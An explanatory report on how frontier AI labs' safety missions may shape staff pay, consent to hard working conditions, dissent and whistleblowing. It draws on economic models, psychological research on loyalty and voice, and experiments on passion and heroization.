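# How a safety mission affects pay, dissent and whistleblowing in AI labs

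## What a safety mission is and what it might do to staff

A safety mission is an organisation's stated purpose of preventing large-scale harm from artificial intelligence, which it gives its staff as a reason for their work. Several frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, have such a mission. The best known are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). Their leaders say publicly that AI could do enormous good but could also end in catastrophe, and that this is why careful people should be the ones to build it.

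People who work for a cause of that size might accept lower pay, longer hours or worse treatment than they would elsewhere, and keep quiet about faults for fear that a complaint would hurt the cause. Or the cause might lead them to complain.

How a safety mission affects staff also matters outside the labs, because staff are often the first people able to see a danger, and sometimes the only ones. They see the training runs, the failed tests and the arguments over whether to release a model at all, while outsiders mostly see the model only after its release. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, described "systemic opacity" in key areas of the industry. It included whistleblower protection among the tools that could reveal more than developers choose to disclose.

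In its October 2026 prospectus, Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*) and acknowledged that people inside the company share the concern. It also disclosed that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly perform its research, including safety research. If that continues, fewer people will see any given step of the work, and more will depend on whether those few speak up.

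### The missions and the companies behind them

OpenAI's mission is to "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The organisation began as a nonprofit in 2015 and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. Since a restructuring in October 2025, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation has controlled OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company that must by law weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation appoints the Group's whole board but held 26% of the shares when the restructuring closed. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining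 47%.

OpenAI has also changed the wording of its mission. In *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, Gioino (2026) reviewed the tax forms OpenAI filed as a nonprofit. For 2022 and 2023, the company gave its mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The 2024 form, released in November 2025, omits both "safely" and the clause about financial return. Alnoor Ebrahim, a scholar of nonprofit accountability at Tufts University, said the change put profit ahead of safety and would make it hard to hold the boards to account.

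The missing "safely" is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 2018 Charter already used the shorter sentence and followed it immediately with a promise to attempt to build "safe and beneficial AGI". OpenAI's *Why our structure must evolve to advance our mission* links the rephrasing to the period when the company turned to investors for the roughly $10 billion it expected AGI to cost. The clause about financial return probably matters more to staff. A researcher who joined in 2017 worked for a nonprofit that described itself as free of any need to make money, while one who does the same job today works for a company with investors to repay and may well own part of it.

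Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the company's purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, can elect a majority of the board. A special share gives the co-founders 50.1% of the vote on most other matters that go to stockholders, and employees receive a class of stock that votes on a few limited questions. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the filing that founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. If so, Anthropic's staff have a formal power that few workers have, though they can use it only with the founders.

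Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Anthropic (2026) put the gross proceeds at about $93.5 billion, or $119.5 billion with a private sale to business partners such as Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out a listing in 2026 and gave the work still to do on safety as a reason, as Ma (2026) reported in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*.

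Google DeepMind has the simplest corporate structure. It is a unit of Google and is wholly owned by Alphabet, an ordinary publicly traded company. DeepMind's stated mission is to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity.

### The race argument

The labs use the race argument to explain why someone who fears a catastrophe from AI would still build it. They argue that a careful lab must keep pace, because otherwise a less careful one would lead.

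The argument for a safety-focused lab starts from the premise that powerful AI is coming whether or not any single lab takes part. The second premise is that how dangerous it is depends on who builds it and how. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, puts great weight on the second premise in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), citing the safeguards developers put in place, the care they take in training and their willingness to hold a model back. Only a lab near the front, the argument goes, can make those choices where they matter most or push rivals to copy them. OpenAI held in its Charter that it had to be at the cutting edge because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". Staying near the front takes money, chips, talented staff and speed. On this reasoning, someone who cares about safety should help the careful lab build quickly.

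Anthropic's version ends more hopefully. In the first of his two essays, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei describes a middle way between leaving the technology to authoritarian powers and building it recklessly fast. A careful and commercially successful lab would lead companies to compete on safety, which he calls a "race to the top".

Every step is open to dispute. A new competitor may speed up the race it joined to make safer. A lab may be no more careful than its rivals, and its staff have an interest in believing otherwise. Fear of a race also doesn't have to lead to racing. In the same Charter, OpenAI pledged to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to AGI first. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) does not include that pledge. Altman instead expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments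 and other labs on serious safety problems "before proceeding further".

The important consequence for staff is that delay itself carries a safety risk. If an engineer asks for two more weeks of testing, a manager can sincerely reply that giving a careless rival two weeks is also dangerous. A hospital or a charity can also ask its workers to think of the cause, but it can seldom add that a competitor's success would be a disaster for everyone.

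In September 2026, Amodei wrote that the labs must slow the pace at which they improve their models' capabilities. The National reported in *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026) that Altman and Elon Musk, the head of xAI, backed him. Trent (2026), a blogger who regards talk of existential risk as marketing for Anthropic, writes in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind did too. This may be a smaller change than it sounds, since Mowshowitz takes the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will let in outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the whole industry does. An employee who thinks the work is going too fast therefore has the chief executive's agreement in principle, but may still have no company decision to cite.

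### Voice, silence, dissent, whistleblowing and exploitation

Examples from a bus garage can illustrate each term. A mechanic notices that the brakes on several buses are wearing out faster than the service schedule allows.

Voice means raising a concern inside the organisation with someone who could act on it. A mechanic who is worried about a car's brakes uses voice if she tells the garage manager, who could change the schedule. Silence means holding back a concern, as she does if she decides that the manager has enough trouble already and carries on working. A mechanic who never noticed a problem with the brakes is not silent in this sense, because he has no concern to hold back.

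Dissent is open disagreement with the organisation's decisions, whether inside it or in public. The mechanic dissents if she argues at a staff meeting that the company was wrong to lengthen the time between services. She can do this without revealing anything, since everyone in the room may already know the facts.

Whistleblowing is the disclosure of suspected wrongdoing or danger by a current or former insider to someone who can act on it. An employee who suspects a danger does this if she sends the inspection sheets to the transport regulator. The term overlaps with voice, because a report of a suspected breach to the company's own compliance office can count as both. Under OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy (2026), employees can go to a manager, the legal department or an anonymous line, and they keep the right to report to government agencies. The company still forbids them to reveal trade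 secrets outside such protected reports.

Exploitation means getting work on terms that are unfair to the worker. Whether the terms are unfair depends on what others get for the same work and who gains from the difference. For example, a garage exploits a newly arrived immigrant if it pays him two-thirds of what it pays another mechanic for the same repairs and keeps the difference as profit, even if he signed the contract and is glad of the job.

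Low pay alone does not meet that definition. A lawyer might leave a commercial firm for a legal aid charity at half her old salary. She knows the figure, she could go back, and the money she gives up pays for help to clients who could not otherwise afford it. She has made a gift, and calling her exploited would ignore her own judgement about how to use her time. That assessment would change if the charity's director were drawing a large salary out of the savings, if the charity had exaggerated what it does for clients, or if she had agreed to half pay and then found herself working every weekend as well.

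Mission framing means presenting a job, a request or a decision as service to the organisation's cause. The framing can be honest, but if a worker agrees to something only because of it, her agreement is poor evidence that the terms are fair. These are the hard cases, and judging them requires looking at the terms themselves and at who gains. At a frontier lab, some of the gains may go to workers through shares, so its research staff may not be underpaid idealists at all.

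### Four claims and an opposite prediction

The worry about safety missions is really four claims, and the evidence for one does not carry over to the next.

1. A mission lowers pay or lengthens hours. The test is to compare people who do similar work with and without a mission. Even a clear gap could arise in two ways, since a mission may attract people who would have worked for less anyway, or it may change what a given person will accept. Economists have built formal models of such motivated workers.
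2. A mission makes poor treatment look fair. This concerns the judgement of workers, managers and onlookers, and it could hold where pay is high. A cancelled holiday that looks like bad management at an advertising agency may look like dedication at a lab.
3. A mission discourages dissent. Staff may fear that criticism will damage the cause, or that colleagues will take the critic for someone who does not care about it. There are also ordinary reasons to keep quiet, such as fear of dismissal, shares that one could lose, or a contract that forbids criticism of the company. At an AI lab all of these can be present together, which makes the mission's own share hard to isolate.
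4. The resulting silence weakens safety. For this to be true, some of the concerns that people hold back must be correct, and someone must have been ready to act on them. It is the hardest of the four to show, because silence leaves few records and an accident that never happened leaves none.

Pay could be excellent at a lab where nobody dares to object. Equally, people could work for little at a place full of argument.

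The opposite prediction is that people who believe in the mission object sooner when the organisation betrays it. A skipped safety test may matter little to someone who joined for the salary, but it defeats the purpose of working there for someone who joined to prevent a catastrophe. The mission also gives objectors a standard that management has already endorsed, so they can present their complaints as loyalty.

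Anthropic's list of staff values could support either staying quiet or speaking up. In *Making AI systems you can rely on*, Anthropic tells employees to put the mission first and calls it "the final arbiter in our decisions". The company says the mission lets people act swiftly together without competing goals pulling them apart, which an employee could fairly take as advice not to hold things up. A few lines later it says that "none of us are bystanders", which she could just as fairly take as an instruction to speak up.

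Much then depends on whether the employee sees a particular decision as a betrayal. The race argument makes this hard to establish, because under it a faster release can count as serving safety. A loosely worded mission makes it harder still, since Ebrahim's point about holding boards to account applies equally to an employee who wants to show that her employer has broken its word.

Both predictions could also be true of the same person, who might put up with long hours and small disappointments for years because of the cause and then resign over a large one. The dismissals and resignations of 2026, including Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon's departure days before Amodei's September essay, are not enough to test the predictions, because believers who stay silent don't make the news. A fair test would compare how people with strong and weak belief in the mission responded to the same lapse.

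## Theories of how a mission changes pay, consent and dissent

Economists have mostly studied how a mission affects pay and effort, while psychologists have focused more on when people committed to a group will criticise it. No single theory covers the whole subject. Where the theories overlap, they sometimes disagree, so evidence can favour one over another.

### Lower bonuses for people who care

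*Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (Besley and Ghatak, 2005) models an employer that hires one worker for a project that will either succeed or fail. The employer cannot see how hard she tries, so it cannot pay her for effort directly. It can pay a fixed wage, plus a bonus if the project succeeds.

Her effort, e, is a number between 0 and 1 that is also the chance of success. Effort costs her e²/2, so each further step is harder than the last. Success brings her the bonus, b. If she believes in the mission, success also brings a satisfaction worth t to her, which economists call intrinsic motivation. She chooses the effort that maximises

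e(b + t) − e²/2

and the answer is e = b + t. Bonus and belief are perfect substitutes here, since an extra 0.1 of either produces the same extra effort.

The employer values success at p and keeps p − b of it after paying the bonus. Leaving the fixed wage aside, it expects to gain (p − b)(b + t). A bigger bonus makes success more likely but leaves the employer less of the proceeds. The best bonus is (p − t)/2, or nothing at all if the worker values success more than the employer does. With p = 0.8, the model gives these results:

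| | No belief in the mission (t = 0) | Belief in the mission (t = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus for success | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Effort, and chance of success | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Bonus she can expect | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Cost of her effort | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| Satisfaction she can expect | 0 | 0.24 |
| Her total gain | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| Employer's gain | 0.16 | 0.36 |

A worker who believes in the mission works 50% harder than one who doesn't, for half the bonus. The bonus she can expect is too small to make up for her effort. But she also values the result, and when that is included, she is much better off than the other worker. She is like a lawyer who takes a job at a legal aid charity for half her old salary. Her lower bonus alone does not show that anyone has exploited her.

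The employer still gains twice as much from her belief as she does (0.20 against 0.10). She would presumably be pleased if p stands for patients treated, but if it stands for profit, part of what she gives up goes to shareholders. The equation is the same in both cases, so the model can't be used to determine whether the terms are fair.

The worker's outcome also depends on whether the mission is real. If success does nothing for the cause, her 0.24 of satisfaction rests on a mistake, and she ends up 0.06 worse off than if she had drawn the fixed wage and made no effort. Besley and Ghatak take motivation as given, so their model leaves out employers that exaggerate their mission to increase motivation. *Raising Awareness*, an article from Walton College, the University of Arkansas's business school, relays researchers' warning that organisations may feign commitment to a cause to win employees'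 loyalty.

The formula for the bonus holds only while the worker has no very good alternative. If other employers, none of which share the mission, offer her a job worth 0.245 more than the fixed wage here, her employer must match that to keep her. Her effort is then 0.7 whether or not she believes in the mission, but her bonus is 0.7 if she doesn't and 0.3 if she does. Competition has raised both bonuses and doubled the gap between them to 0.4, the full value of her belief. If a rival shares the mission, she can get that 0.4 of satisfaction in either place, and neither employer can easily pay her less because of it. So a safety mission need not mean low pay when several labs with such missions want the same people.

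Besley and Ghatak cite hospitals as evidence for their model. For-profit hospitals use performance bonuses for managers significantly more, relative to base salary, than nonprofit hospitals do. That fits the model, but the reason may instead be that for-profit hospitals have targets that are easier to measure. The comparison also doesn't measure wage gaps between the sectors.

In the model, abandoning the mission also reduces effort. If the employer drops the cause after hiring the believer on a bonus of 0.2, her effort falls from 0.6 to 0.2, half that of a worker hired for money in the first place. Besley and Ghatak call this risk "mission drift" and see it as a reason to have trustees who guard the mission, a role that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to play. Giving staff some say in the mission can also benefit the employer. In one of their examples, the employer and the worker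 want somewhat different missions and can write the mission into the contract. The employer does best to settle halfway, because the worker's extra motivation saves it money on bonuses.

### The cause as something the employer owes

In Besley and Ghatak's model, a worker puts in less effort when the cause disappears, but she does not feel wronged and so has no grounds for complaint.

*Violations of principle* (Thompson and Bunderson, 2003) starts from the psychological contract, meaning what an employee believes that she and her employer owe each other, much of it unwritten. Researchers had usually described these contracts as exchanges of work for money or of loyalty for security and support. Thompson and Bunderson add "ideological currency", meaning that an employer can also owe its staff the pursuit of a cause. An employer that abandons the cause then breaches the contract, even if it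 pays everyone on time and treats them well.

An employee who works weekends at a lab may see progress on safety as part of what the lab gives her in return. As long as she believes the lab is making that progress, she has no reason to feel cheated, and an outsider who looks only at her hours and salary will misread the bargain. If she comes to think that the lab has stopped caring about safety, then in her view it has not kept its side of the bargain. Her complaint is also harder to dismiss as selfish than a complaint about a pension, because most of the people the lab has let down are outside it.

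AI labs word their missions so loosely that it is hard to tell when a lab has breached its mission. Staff can much more easily hold a company to a narrower promise, such as running a named test before every release.

Employees can also have more than one idea of what their employer owes them. In *How work ideologies shape the psychological contracts of professional employees*, Bunderson argues that doctors see their organisation as having both a professional and an administrative role, and that their response to a broken promise depends on which role it concerns. By analogy, a safety researcher might tolerate a badly run expenses system but be furious about a badly run safety evaluation.

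There is some evidence that employees consider an employer's ideological promises when judging what they owe it. *Ideological currency in psychological contracts* (2011) found that, among Dutch middle managers in education, whether the employer had kept those promises helped to explain how much the managers felt they owed in return, beyond what the other promises in the contract explained. The study measured felt obligation, so it bears more directly on why employees consent to sacrifices than on why they protest when promises are broken.

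### Exit, voice and loyalty

An employee who thinks her organisation is getting worse can leave or try to change it. Hirschman (1970), in *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, called these responses exit and voice. Voice covers any attempt to put things right by speaking up, from a quiet word with a manager to open dissent.

Voice and exit carry different information. Lowenstein (2025) gives the example of a restaurant customer who tells the waitress that the hamburger is overcooked. She then knows what is wrong, whether or not she acts on it. If the customer just stops coming, the restaurant has to guess why. Similarly, a lab has to guess why an employee resigned without explanation. Exit also rules out using voice later, whereas someone who has complained can complain again or leave.

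Loyalty affects the choice by making it harder to leave. Zhang's review of the book distinguishes loyalty from faith, because a loyal member has roughly calculated that over time "the right turns will more than balance the wrong ones". Loyalty matters because the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave, and Hirschman argued that their departure can fatally weaken voice among those who remain. If a safety mission persuades the most worried researchers to stay at a lab, the lab keeps its best critics.

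It is less certain that they will then criticise anything. The Canadian magazine Policy Options explains in its account of the book that a complaint has force because the person making it could leave. Loyalty can also turn into complacency about decline. A manager who knows that an employee would never quit has one less reason to listen to her.

In his chapter on American immigrants, Hirschman argued that they had a strong need to like the country because they had sacrificed a lot to enter it. He expected such people to put off admitting any doubts. Once they can no longer suppress their doubts, they may move elsewhere within the country or blame themselves for being unhappy. If the country is too obviously at fault, they turn to voice "with unusual force", to make it the place they had wanted it to be.

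Hirschman's argument could apply to a researcher who gave up an academic career to join an AI lab and told sceptical friends that it was the responsible company. Having given up a lot to join, she might change teams, decide that she doesn't understand the strategy, or eventually protest loudly. If she protested after years of quiet, an observer could mistake this for a sudden change of heart. However, Hirschman's evidence here is historical and concerns a nation that few of its citizens could imagine leaving, and moving from one AI company to another is much easier.

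A researcher who resigns over a dangerous model is still exposed to its risks, unlike a dissatisfied diner, who can avoid a restaurant by not going back.

### When committed members dissent

The psychologist Dominic Packer's normative conflict model addresses when loyal people speak up, a question Hirschman left open. The Group Processes Lab's *Research Program*, a description of Packer's research, starts from the usual view that people who identify strongly with a group conform to it because they want to be good members and keep the group together. Packer's model predicts that they will normally conform, but will challenge a group norm if they think it is harming the group. The "conflict" is between what the group does and a better standard the member thinks it should meet.

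In experiments testing this idea, Packer and Alison Chasteen found that strongly identified members were willing to dissent after thinking about how a norm could harm their group, but not after thinking about how it could harm individuals. At a lab with a safety mission, a committed employee could therefore put up with exhausting hours, which look like harm to individuals, but object to a skipped test, which looks like harm to the lab and its purpose. A manager who wanted to keep employees quiet about the test might present the objection as one person's discomfort.

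*Loyal rebels?* (2017) applies the model to workplace "constructive deviance", which means breaking an organisation's rules with the honest intention of helping it or the people it serves. Among students with jobs, stronger identification was associated with more of this rule-breaking only when they saw a conflict between the rules and a better standard. Among working adults, the association appeared only when they felt strong psychological discomfort. The findings support Packer, but they also mean that commitment does not increase dissent when staff see no conflict.

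Jung and Choi (2025), in *Voices of Loyal Members*, tested Hirschman's and Packer's theories together on 455 cadets at a South Korean military college and the officers who supervised them. Cadets who identified more strongly with the institution spoke up more, even when the analysis controlled for how well they got on with their superiors and how supported they felt. Cadets who spoke up more also received better appraisals, but only if they identified strongly with the institution. This suggests that commitment makes members more willing to speak up and their superiors more willing to listen. However, the college has an honour system that encourages members to speak up, so the result may not apply to places that discourage it.

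Earlier studies of loyalty and voice had found mixed results, which may be partly because they measured different kinds of loyalty. Jung and Choi distinguish identification, where membership becomes part of who a person is, from affective commitment, which is closer to liking the place. One earlier study measured affective commitment and found no link with voice. Enjoying a job at a lab may therefore have quite different effects on voice from seeing oneself as a guardian of its mission.

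*Social Identity and Dissent* reports experiments in which left- and right-leaning Israelis punished members of their own camp more for breaking a norm when the breach moved the member towards the rival camp. People who identified strongly with their camp were especially punitive. Under the race argument, many safety concerns, such as an engineer's request for a delay, can look like help for a careless competitor, and the engineer's most committed colleagues may react most harshly.

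Good leaders can also reduce dissent without threatening anybody. *The double-edged sword effect of ethical leadership on constructive deviance* hypothesises that ethical leaders improve an organisation's norms and persuade staff that the norms are legitimate, so staff feel less normative conflict and less often break rules to help the organisation. Staff may then object less because there is less to object to, or because they trust the leader enough to let a real fault pass without comment. A chief executive who publicly worries about AI going too fast, as Amodei has done, could have either effect.

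### Fairness against loyalty

Packer describes loyal members who criticize their group for its own good. Other research treats loyalty as an obstacle to speaking up, because reporting a colleague or an employer can feel like betrayal even when it is right.

Waytz, Dungan and Young (2013) argue in *The whistleblower's dilemma and the fairness–loyalty tradeoff* that a potential whistleblower has to weigh fairness, which means treating everyone the same, against loyalty, which means favouring one's own side. In one of their five studies with online workers, 142 people wrote short essays on why it is more important to be just than loyal, or the reverse, and then rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to report offences ranging from stealing a dollar from a tip jar to a fatal stabbing. The fairness group averaged 4.98 and the loyalty group 4.47. Most of the difference came from cases where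 the offender was a friend or relative, and the essays hardly affected willingness to report a stranger.

Another study measured something closer to behaviour. In it, 157 people wrote about either fairness or loyalty among online workers, then saw a careless piece of work supposedly done by another worker. They could recommend blocking that worker from future jobs. Those who had written about fairness were more willing to report the worker (4.36 versus 3.72 on a seven-point scale). These effects are modest, and the people reporting risked nothing, but the results suggest that a few minutes of writing about fairness can make people more willing to report others, at least briefly.

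Dungan, Young and Waytz (2019), in *The power of moral concerns in predicting whistleblowing decisions*, looked for the same pattern in a survey of 42,020 US federal employees. Among those who had seen illegal or wasteful activity in the previous year, 1,764 reported it to someone able to act and 1,312 did not report it at all. Each extra point on a five-point scale of concern for others was associated with 32% higher odds of reporting, and each extra point on a four-point loyalty scale with about 12% lower odds. The loyalty result became only marginally significant when the researchers controlled for how frequent and costly the wrongdoing was. Employees answered the survey after the event, so those who had stayed silent may have stressed loyalty to justify their silence. Only 4% of the cases involved a danger to public health or safety, the kind of wrongdoing that matters most at an AI lab.

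The scale measured loyalty as worry about harming colleagues or the organisation's reputation. Packer's model is about identification with an organisation, and someone who identifies with it may decide that covering up a fault would harm it more than a scandal would. Both theories can be right if they describe different parts of loyalty.

A mission that names humanity could also encourage whistleblowing. Waytz and colleagues suggest presenting whistleblowing as a "larger loyalty" to society. In a New York Times article, they also proposed that organisations wanting more whistleblowing could emphasise fairness in their mission statements. *Conflicting Loyalties* (van Houwelingen, Bobocel and Okimoto, 2025) tested a related idea in three studies with 929 people in total. When loyalty was on people's minds, those who thought about the situation more abstractly were more likely to report wrongdoing.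 The third study, which was correlational, linked this partly to a stronger sense of belonging with all humanity.

A safety mission encourages this kind of abstract thinking, which should favour whistleblowing. But staff also hear the race argument, that humanity stays safe through the careful lab's success. Those who accept it no longer feel the conflict between loyalty to the company and loyalty to humanity that might have made them speak up.

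### The arithmetic of very high stakes

None of these theories deals directly with an employer whose staff think that human survival may depend on their work. A simple calculation shows how such stakes could affect the decision to speak up. It does not come from the works above, and its numbers are invented.

Speaking up is worthwhile if

(gain in safety − harm to the careful lab) × stakes > personal cost

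The gain is how much a concern would lower the chance of disaster if the lab heard it. The harm is how much it would raise that chance by slowing or discrediting the lab and so helping a more careless rival. The stakes are how bad the disaster would be, on a scale where losing the job counts as 1.

| Stakes | Gain in safety | Harm to the careful lab | Bracket × stakes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
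| 100 | 0.020 | 0.015 | 0.5 | Stay silent, because the job is worth more |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0.020 | 0.015 | 5,000,000 | Speak |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0.020 | 0.021 | −1,000,000 | Stay silent, even if speaking costs nothing |

With stakes of 100, the personal loss from speaking determines the choice. That loss hardly matters when the stakes are a billion, and the choice then depends almost entirely on whether the bracketed term is positive or negative. At those stakes, raising the estimate of harm from 0.015 to 0.021 turns an overwhelming case for speaking into an overwhelming case for silence, and nobody can estimate the harm to the third decimal place.

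The way a manager describes the mission can make an employee more or less willing to speak out. Dwelling on what a careless rival would do with an extra month makes speaking out seem more harmful, while saying that a lab that hides its faults has already failed at its mission makes it seem more beneficial. A manager can make either argument sincerely, but an employee who owns shares in the lab also has a personal reason to find the first more convincing.

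The arithmetic is more one-sided for long hours and low pay. Suppose an employee values a free weekend at 0.01 and thinks that working through it will lower the chance of disaster by one in ten million. If she values preventing disaster at a billion on the same scale, the expected benefit of working is 100, or ten thousand times the value of the weekend. The same reasoning applies to every later weekend until she is too tired to be useful. She needs only to believe that the lab is reducing the danger on balance. If she stops believing that, the same stakes become a reason to work less or leave.

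The estimated harm from speaking up also depends on whom an employee tells. Raising a concern with a manager reveals nothing to rivals and need not damage the lab's reputation, so the estimated harm is smaller than for a disclosure to a newspaper. An employee who believes the race argument could therefore consistently argue hard in meetings and say nothing outside the lab. But managers may ignore her, so the estimated gain is smaller too.

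People don't actually do this calculation, and many would think it wrong to hide a danger whatever the result. But it shows why the familiar picture of a frightened employee weighing her conscience against her salary may not fit a lab. Someone who would gladly give up her job for the cause might stay silent because she thinks speaking up would hurt the cause.

### Where the predictions differ

Suppose a lab promises to run a safety test before every release, then skips it to launch a model a month early. Besley and Ghatak's model predicts that staff who believed in the mission will work less hard, and that a large enough bonus will restore their effort. If Thompson and Bunderson are right that the mission is a currency separate from pay, a raise should do little to reduce the grievance. A lab could test which explanation fits better by raising pay after such a lapse and then surveying its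 staff.

Hirschman predicts that the people who gave up most to join will be the slowest to admit that anything is wrong and, if they stay, the loudest once they do. Packer's model predicts that the most committed staff will object more than their colleagues, provided they see a skipped test as harming the lab or its purpose. On Waytz, Dungan and Young's account, a reminder to be fair could lead an employee to report the skipped test without changing how much harm she thinks it did to the lab.

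The high-stakes calculation differs from all the other theories on what would persuade a silent employee to speak. If she stays silent because speaking would hurt her personally, legal protection or a guarantee that she keeps her shares should help. If she believes that speaking would let a careless rival take the lead, neither will help much, but learning that the rival has also agreed to wait could change her mind.

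## Experiments on whether a good cause makes bad treatment acceptable

An experiment can show whether a cause changes what people will accept or only attracts people who would have accepted less anyway. Researchers randomly choose some people to read about a cause, so the groups are otherwise alike on average. They then compare what each group accepts or approves of.

In some of these experiments, onlookers or managers judge how a company treats someone else. In others, researchers hire people for real jobs and vary what these workers hear about the employer. The participants have been students, managers, gig workers and members of the public, so applying the results to AI lab staff requires assuming that they would respond similarly.

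### Passion as a reason to ask for more

Kim, Campbell and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding contemporary forms of exploitation*, tested whether people find poor treatment more legitimate when the worker seems passionate about the job. They ran seven studies and a meta-analysis, which pools the results of several studies. More than 2,400 people took part, including students, managers and people recruited online, according to the Duke University press release *Love your job?* (2019).

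In one study, participants read about an artist who was either strongly passionate about his job or less so. Those who read about the passionate artist thought it more legitimate for his boss to call him away from a day in the park with his family, or to have him clean the office bathroom.

In another study, participants found such demands more legitimate for artists and social workers than for store clerks and bill collectors. The broadcaster KQED also lists animal trainers and ecologists among the jobs that people associated with passion. Comparing occupations gives weaker evidence than the artist study, because occupations also differ in pay, status and normal hours. But it is more relevant to a safety mission, since social workers are usually passionate about helping people, while artists may only be passionate about painting.

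Kim and colleagues propose that people tolerate bad treatment of passionate workers because of two beliefs. They believe that the worker would have volunteered for the extra task if given the chance, and that the work is its own reward, so the employer owes less money. Each belief helped to explain the results statistically in five of the studies. This evidence is weaker than the evidence for the main finding because the researchers chose at random who read about a passionate worker, but participants formed the beliefs themselves. Someone who had already decided that a request was fine might have adopted a belief to justify it.

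The two beliefs may not apply equally at an AI lab. The belief that work is its own reward fits an engineer who loves training models. A researcher who joined because AI frightens her may not enjoy the work, but her manager could easily assume she would volunteer for anything that might prevent a catastrophe.

A manager might be right that a passionate employee enjoys the work more than her colleagues do. Kim and colleagues, quoted in Gold (2019), *Duke Fuqua's Kay*, see nothing wrong with letting keen employees spend more time on a project. They object when managers, who control promotions, ask passionate workers to do more than others because they enjoy the job more. An employee in that position cannot easily refuse, so her agreement is weak evidence that she wanted the extra work. She also does more than her colleagues for the same pay, so the company gets the extra work without paying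 for it.

People also infer passion from bad treatment. In another of the studies, participants who read about a PhD student rated the student as more passionate if the adviser was verbally abusive and set unreasonable deadlines than if the adviser behaved decently. Someone who sees exhausted staff at a lab could likewise conclude that they must be devoted, and then decide that devoted people don't mind being exhausted. Kim and colleagues found that the link between seeing workers as passionate and accepting their bad treatment was strongest among people who believe that people generally get what they deserve.

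Psychologists distinguish two kinds of passion, which *Love your job?* treats as one. Harmonious passion is a strong interest that a person takes up freely and can put down, while obsessive passion crowds out the rest of life. Across five studies with 1,849 participants in total, *Passion as a Moral Cue* (2026) examined how seeing either kind in a worker affects people's moral expectations of her and the roles they give her. At an AI lab, fear for humanity could produce either kind. One researcher may work late because she is absorbed in a problem, and another because she would feel guilty if she went home. The second is much less free to refuse another task, even though both work the same hours.

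### Heroes and loyal employees

A lab with a safety mission might describe its staff as something close to heroes, people who make sacrifices for others. In *The consequences of heroization for exploitation*, Stanley and Kay (2024) tested the effects of the hero label in nine preregistered studies, recording their plans before collecting the data. The Stanford Social Innovation Review describes one in which American participants saw posters of nurses and veterans in superhero capes, or the same posters with the capes edited out. Participants then judged whether these workers should take extra shifts without pay or accept pay cuts.

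Hero imagery reduced participants' opposition to exploiting the people portrayed as heroes. Participants assumed that heroes are selfless, so asking them to work for free would simply let them act on their values. This assumption can be badly wrong. Stanley points out, for example, that the main attractions of military service are steady pay, job security and benefits.

Being seen as a hero can also affect which jobs people are considered suited to later. The Psychologist, a British magazine, reports on 11 related studies in which Americans saw veterans as selfless heroes and therefore as better suited to lower-paid work, for example at an aid agency instead of an investment bank. They thought so even when the veteran was qualified for both. A researcher known for caring about AI safety might face the same assumption when she negotiates her salary.

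Newer research partly contradicts Stanley and Kay. In a survey of 840 UK residents for the University of Kent's *Hard to be a Hero*, people who thought an occupation more heroic were also more likely to support its workers' demands for better conditions. In a follow-up experiment, also with 840 people, the Kent researchers described psychiatrists or underwater welders as exposed to risk or as helpful to others. Earlier tests had shown that both descriptions make these jobs seem more heroic.

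| What participants were asked about | Effect of describing the job as risky | Effect of describing the job as helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the workers would accept exploitative policies | More likely | More likely |
| Their own support for those policies | Lower | No clear change |
| Their support for the workers' demands | Higher on one of two measures | No clear change |

Most of these effects were small, but they fit the theory poorly. Kim and colleagues and Stanley and Kay both rely on people concluding that it is fine to ask something of a worker because she would accept it. Participants in the Kent experiment thought that the workers would put up with exploitative policies, but this did not increase their support for those policies. A safety mission is probably more like the helpful description than the risky one, since lab staff face little more personal danger than anyone else.

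The Kent researchers also tried Stanley and Kay's approach directly. They gave 581 Brazilians an account of a police raid in Rio de Janeiro that killed more than a hundred people. One version called the officers "heroic" throughout and included a cartoon of one of them in a cape. The label did not make the officers seem more heroic or change any of the other outcomes on the researchers' heroism scale. It did affect how strongly readers condemned the use of force. This is a poor test of the claim about nurses, because a word and a cartoon may do little to change people's minds about a notorious raid.

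In the Kent research, people who saw an occupation as heroic also found it less acceptable to criticise its members and were more willing to protect those who broke rules. If the public came to see a careful AI lab as heroic, it might excuse lapses that it would condemn at another company. The mission would then weaken outside pressure on the lab even if its own staff spoke freely.

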